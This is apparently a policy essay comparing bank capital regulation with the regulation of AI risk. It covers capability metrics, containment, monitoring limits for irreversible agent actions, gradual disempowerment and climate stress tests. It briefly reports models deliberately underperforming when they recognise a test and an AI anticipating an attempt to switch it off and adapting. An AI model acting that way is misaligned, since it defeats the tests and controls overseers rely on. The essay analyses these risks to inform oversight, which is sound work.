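A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital. The example bank has £100 of assets and £94 of debts, so if it claimed £8 of capital, an auditor could show that the figures don't add up. Capital ratios and the G-SIB score depend on this kind of check. Accounts can still mislead, as Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio did, but the bank had disclosed its bond losses in dollars, so anyone could subtract them from its capital.

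Regulators have no such check on AI capability. They can count the operations used to train a model, but Hacker and colleagues note that new training methods and more efficient computing have already cast doubt on the EU's compute threshold. They can also test the model, but Mehta cites research in which models did worse on purpose when they recognised a test.

Human influence is even harder to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents it as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Whoever assigns the number must judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The number also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, so a country run by a few thousand people might score the same as one where most citizens have a say.

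Rough indicators, such as labour's share of national income, are only a partial substitute. They could prompt an authority to make a decision, but they cannot show how much protection is enough, which is what a capital requirement is meant to do.

### Loss absorption

Capital requirements, buffers and surcharges all assume that money set aside now can pay for a loss later. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain why this fails for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing records. The two Federal Reserve economists, who were writing in a personal capacity, give three reasons:

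- Capital and financial losses are both in money, but there is no agreed exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a mistaken payment and a broken rule.
- £1 of capital covers £1 of loss from either mortgages or fraud, but a firm cannot convert spare human reviewers into the ability to undo an agent's actions.
- A later payment can make good a financial loss, but nothing can make leaked data secret again.

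In AI, the substitute is containment, which includes limits on what an agent can reach, human review, ways to reverse its actions, and off switches. Each reduces some harms but not others, so a regulator cannot combine them into one ratio.

Containing one agent does little to prevent a gradual loss of political influence. The closest equivalent to a capital buffer might be spare human capacity. For example, a hospital whose staff can still work without AI could more easily stop using a system that turned out to be harmful. Like bank capital, this capacity costs money every year, and competition would tend to erode it unless a rule required it. Although it would help people change course, it could not compensate for harm already done.

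### Past crises

The Basel Committee based its buffer thresholds on past banking crises, of which there have been roughly a hundred, according to the Geneva Report. Nobody has observed a society losing control to AI, so regulators have no comparable record for setting a threshold or designing a stress scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, an assumption that past data cannot confirm.

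A period without a disaster would not show that the risk is low, either. If the chance of a disaster were 20% a year, a decade would still pass without one about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Past crises give finance less of an advantage over AI than their number suggests. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) report in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. Crises share basic causes, such as high leverage, but the details that a rule must address differ each time, and regulators often learn only afterwards which data mattered.

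Danielsson and Uthemann contrast this with microprudential supervision, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little damage. Similarly, AI developers and testers can collect many examples of one model misbehaving, but almost none of harm that arises from the industry as a whole. Mehta's simulated incidents would only partly make up for this lack of data, because they could not show how likely a real disaster is.

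### Market prices

Lenders lose money if a bank fails, so they charge it more or withdraw their funding when they think it has become riskier. SRISK and CoVaR use share prices to detect changes in risk, and the Basel disclosure rules rely on investors to act on what banks publish.

An AI developer's investors have less reason than a bank's to watch for harm to society, because most of it would fall on other people. If the company grew by replacing workers across the economy, its shares would probably rise. Compulsory liability insurance could put a price on smaller harms, such as those from a faulty medical system, but no insurer could compensate a whole population for losing political power.

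Even in finance, market-based measures were better at ranking firms than at predicting crises, so the lack of market prices is a smaller problem for AI regulators than it might seem. They would still need another way to rank companies, and Mehta's incident reports are one candidate.

### Rescue

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve could calm the Treasury market because investors needed dollars, which it could create. Mehta points out that no authority has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned AI system has spread. Financial regulators can accept some risk of failure because they have this last resort, but the same degree of risk would be less acceptable in AI.

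In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) doubts that an off switch would be an adequate substitute, even within finance. Firms may depend on the AI system to operate, so switching it off could cause more disruption than leaving it on. Spare human capacity would help with that problem, but not with two others: several firms' systems may be interacting, and an AI system may anticipate the attempt to switch it off and adapt.

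Danielsson thinks central banks can still use money to stop a panic that trading systems have caused. He suggests that they announce in advance how far prices must fall before they step in, because AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. That remedy works when the immediate problem is a shortage of cash, so it would not help against a loss of control over an AI system.

### Speed

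Credit booms take years to develop, so regulators can give banks up to a year's notice of a higher countercyclical buffer and two years' notice of a new G-SIB surcharge.

If a measure of AI capability doubled every four months, it would be eight times as high after a year's notice and 64 times as high after two years. Mehta therefore proposes measuring trends over weeks or a few quarters. He would also tighten the rules immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold that regulators had announced in advance, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks.

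Automatic triggers can replace slow deliberation, but they leave less time to notice that a measure is wrong. For gradual disempowerment, inaction bias may be a bigger problem than slow procedures. If people lose influence over decades, regulators will have time to act, but each year's change may look too small to justify an unpopular decision.

### Harm from success

The G-SIB score and the stress tests both deal with bank failure. An AI company could be profitable, reliable and popular with its customers, and so pass any test of this kind, while helping to make people less necessary to the economy.

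*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes one way this could begin. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully independent AI systems. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, firms will still choose them, and more of the economy's important work will drift away from what people want.

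*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the political result to rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. The paper wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman, among others, as living in abject poverty. Those two countries are better evidence of a different danger, that people can be materially comfortable and still have little say in how their country is run.

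The paper proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. But a government that relied on this tax would be relying on revenue from AI. The tax would protect people only if they kept enough political power to decide how the government spent the money.

Macroprudential regulation offers one precedent for restraining an industry while it is doing well, since regulators raise the countercyclical buffer while banks are making good profits. But they raise it to prepare for later losses, whereas an AI version would have to treat growing dependence on AI as a concern in itself, even if no crash ever followed.

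### Irreversible events

Banking crises are very costly, but economies recover from them, and regulators can correct the rules afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A low score for people's current influence would therefore not show whether they could regain it.

In August 2026 Nagaraj and Lee published a mathematical result about irreversible actions by AI agents, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall. If such events happen at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one is:

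*probability = 1 − e^(−rate × time)*

Monitoring does not appear in the formula, so better monitoring cannot lower the probability. Only a lower rate can, which requires removing the dangerous action from the agent's reach. With rates chosen for illustration, the probabilities are:

| Period | Rate of 1% a year | Rate of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 years | 39% | 22% |
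| 100 years | 63% | 39% |

At any constant rate above zero, the probability eventually approaches 100%.

The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the irreversible act takes no time, so a monitor learns of it only when it is too late. The second is that the rate depends only on which actions the agent can take, and monitors cannot change it while the agent is running. Nagaraj and Lee let the rate vary in an extension, and monitoring still makes no difference as long as it cannot influence that variation.

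Monitoring works well against harm that builds up. In one example, a trading agent drifts towards a borrowing limit that it would reach in 20 seconds. Monitors that check it every tenth of a second detect the problem after about 3.5 seconds on average. Monitors that check every 30 seconds would take more than 17 minutes, because reliable detection requires several readings.

The first assumption fails if the act takes time to become final. If a bank holds every payment for an hour, a monitor has an hour to stop a bad one. Nagaraj and Lee count this delay as prevention, because someone has to build it into the system beforehand.

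The second assumption is more open to dispute, and the conclusion follows almost directly from it. A hijacked agent may behave strangely for several minutes before it does anything irreversible. A monitor that cut off its access then would lower the chance of disaster, but the model rules this out. The result is therefore convincing for sudden acts without warning signs, but much less so for others.

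It also does not apply directly to gradual disempowerment, which has no single moment at which everything is lost. Monitors would have plenty of time to notice the trend, but by the time people agreed on what it meant, they might no longer have the power to reverse it. For both kinds of harm, regulators have fewer chances than in finance to try a rule, watch it fail and improve it.

### Advantages for AI regulators

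AI is easier to regulate than finance in some ways. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and Danielsson names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as the emerging oligopoly. In finance, the Federal Reserve's stress test alone covers 32 banks, and thousands of other firms can take over lending that banks give up.

Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need huge amounts of electricity and specialised chips. A data centre is harder to move abroad than a loan, which a bank can shift to a foreign affiliate with some paperwork. Mehta mentions proposals to monitor computing power and to build means of verification into the chips.

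Testers can also run the same AI model thousands of times under different conditions. Bank supervisors cannot create a recession to test a real bank, so they have to rely on models of how the bank would respond.

Each advantage has a limit. With only a few developers, many firms also share the same faults, and Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents built on a shared model does not diversify this risk. Chip tracking reveals more about training than about later use, and once a developer has published a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. These advantages should help most against dangerous capabilities at leading developers, and less against disempowerment, which would result from millions of separate decisions by the firms and people who use AI.

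### False assurance

Mehta considers a harder objection to his own plan, that its ratios and tiers might make AI look well controlled without making it safer. This could happen because the metrics are estimates based on other estimates, AI may advance too fast for careful supervision, and the American agency that would run the system is currently little inclined to enforce it. Hacker and colleagues report that some scholars already criticise the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk as "risk theatre".

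Finance has the same problem even with better data, as Dexia's comfortable pass in the 2011 European stress test showed.

Mehta replies that he is copying each bank tool's function, not its form. For example, a rule that requires more testing for more dangerous models could do the job of risk weights without requiring any capital. He also presents the metrics as evidence-gathering tools that a pilot could prove wrong. If models with high robustness scores misbehaved in simulated incidents as often as models with low ones, the score would have failed.

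This is a good answer for a pilot, but his full plan would use the scores to decide how freely a company could use a model. Companies and officials would then have reason to trust a passing score, even if no one had shown that it predicted safety. Copying the function also cannot help when the function depends on a condition that AI lacks, as loss absorption does.

### Climate risk as an earlier test

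Central banks have already tried to apply their tools to climate change, which resembles AI in some ways. It may cause irreversible damage, past data are a poor guide to it, and much of the harm falls outside the financial system. Supervisors responded with climate stress tests, which estimate how extreme weather or a sudden move away from fossil fuels would affect banks and other financial firms.

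*Climate Scenario Analysis by Jurisdictions* (2022), a joint report by the FSB and the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), an association of central banks and supervisors, surveyed 67 climate scenario exercises by 53 institutions. Authorities had completed 35 of them, compared with four in a survey a year earlier. Most found that the losses were manageable for their domestic financial systems, at least for now.

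Many authorities thought these estimates were too low. The exercises often left out feedback between firms, forced sales of assets and sudden shifts in the climate, and the data had large gaps. In most cases the findings led to no new requirements for banks or for the system as a whole.

That was partly by design. *Stress-testing banks for climate change risk*, a comparison of early practice published by the BIS, describes the tests as exploratory and not expected to raise capital requirements. The ECB also treated its climate test as a learning exercise. It found that 60% of banks lacked a well-integrated way to test climate risk, according to Private Banker International's *Why climate stress tests are not fit for purpose*, but the results did not affect their capital requirements.

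The NGFS proposed going further in September 2026. Its new guide suggests that authorities could require extra capital from banks that lend heavily to high-emission industries or have many mortgages in flood-prone areas. But *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reports that no authority has yet introduced a blanket climate buffer.

By then the United States had largely withdrawn from this work. Its three main bank regulators had left the NGFS by February 2025, according to Banking Dive. That September, FSOC disbanded its two climate committees to concentrate on what Bessent called "core financial stability issues" (Bloomberg Government's *US Treasury Scraps Financial Oversight Groups on Climate Risk* (2025)).

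On 16 October the regulators withdrew the climate-risk principles they had issued for large banks two years earlier. They did so because existing rules already require banks to manage all material risks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025). Orrick's *Prudential regulators rescind interagency climate risk management principles for large banks* (2025) reports that the regulators also worried the principles could "distract" from other risks.

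American pressure also affected the international rules. The Basel Committee made its framework for disclosing climate risks voluntary, as ESG Today's *Basel Committee Releases Voluntary Framework for Banks’ Disclosure of Climate Risks* reports. But its members refused to dissolve their climate task force, according to American Banker's *Basel Committee resists US pressure to downplay climate risk*. In November 2025, the committee agreed to further analyze how extreme weather affects banks (Basel Committee 2025).

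The climate stress tests may have correctly shown that banks could cope, in which case higher capital requirements would have been a mistake. But the tests measured only losses at financial firms, which are a small part of what people fear from climate change. A stress test of AI's effect on banks would be similarly narrow, because banks could pass it even in a country where most people had lost their influence.

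Climate policy at least has other authorities, such as environment ministries, that can limit emissions directly. Central banks also had legal powers over the firms they tested and decades of experience testing them. An AI regulator would start with less legal power and less experience. Its early work would be just as easy to cancel if it consisted of voluntary principles and exercises without consequences.
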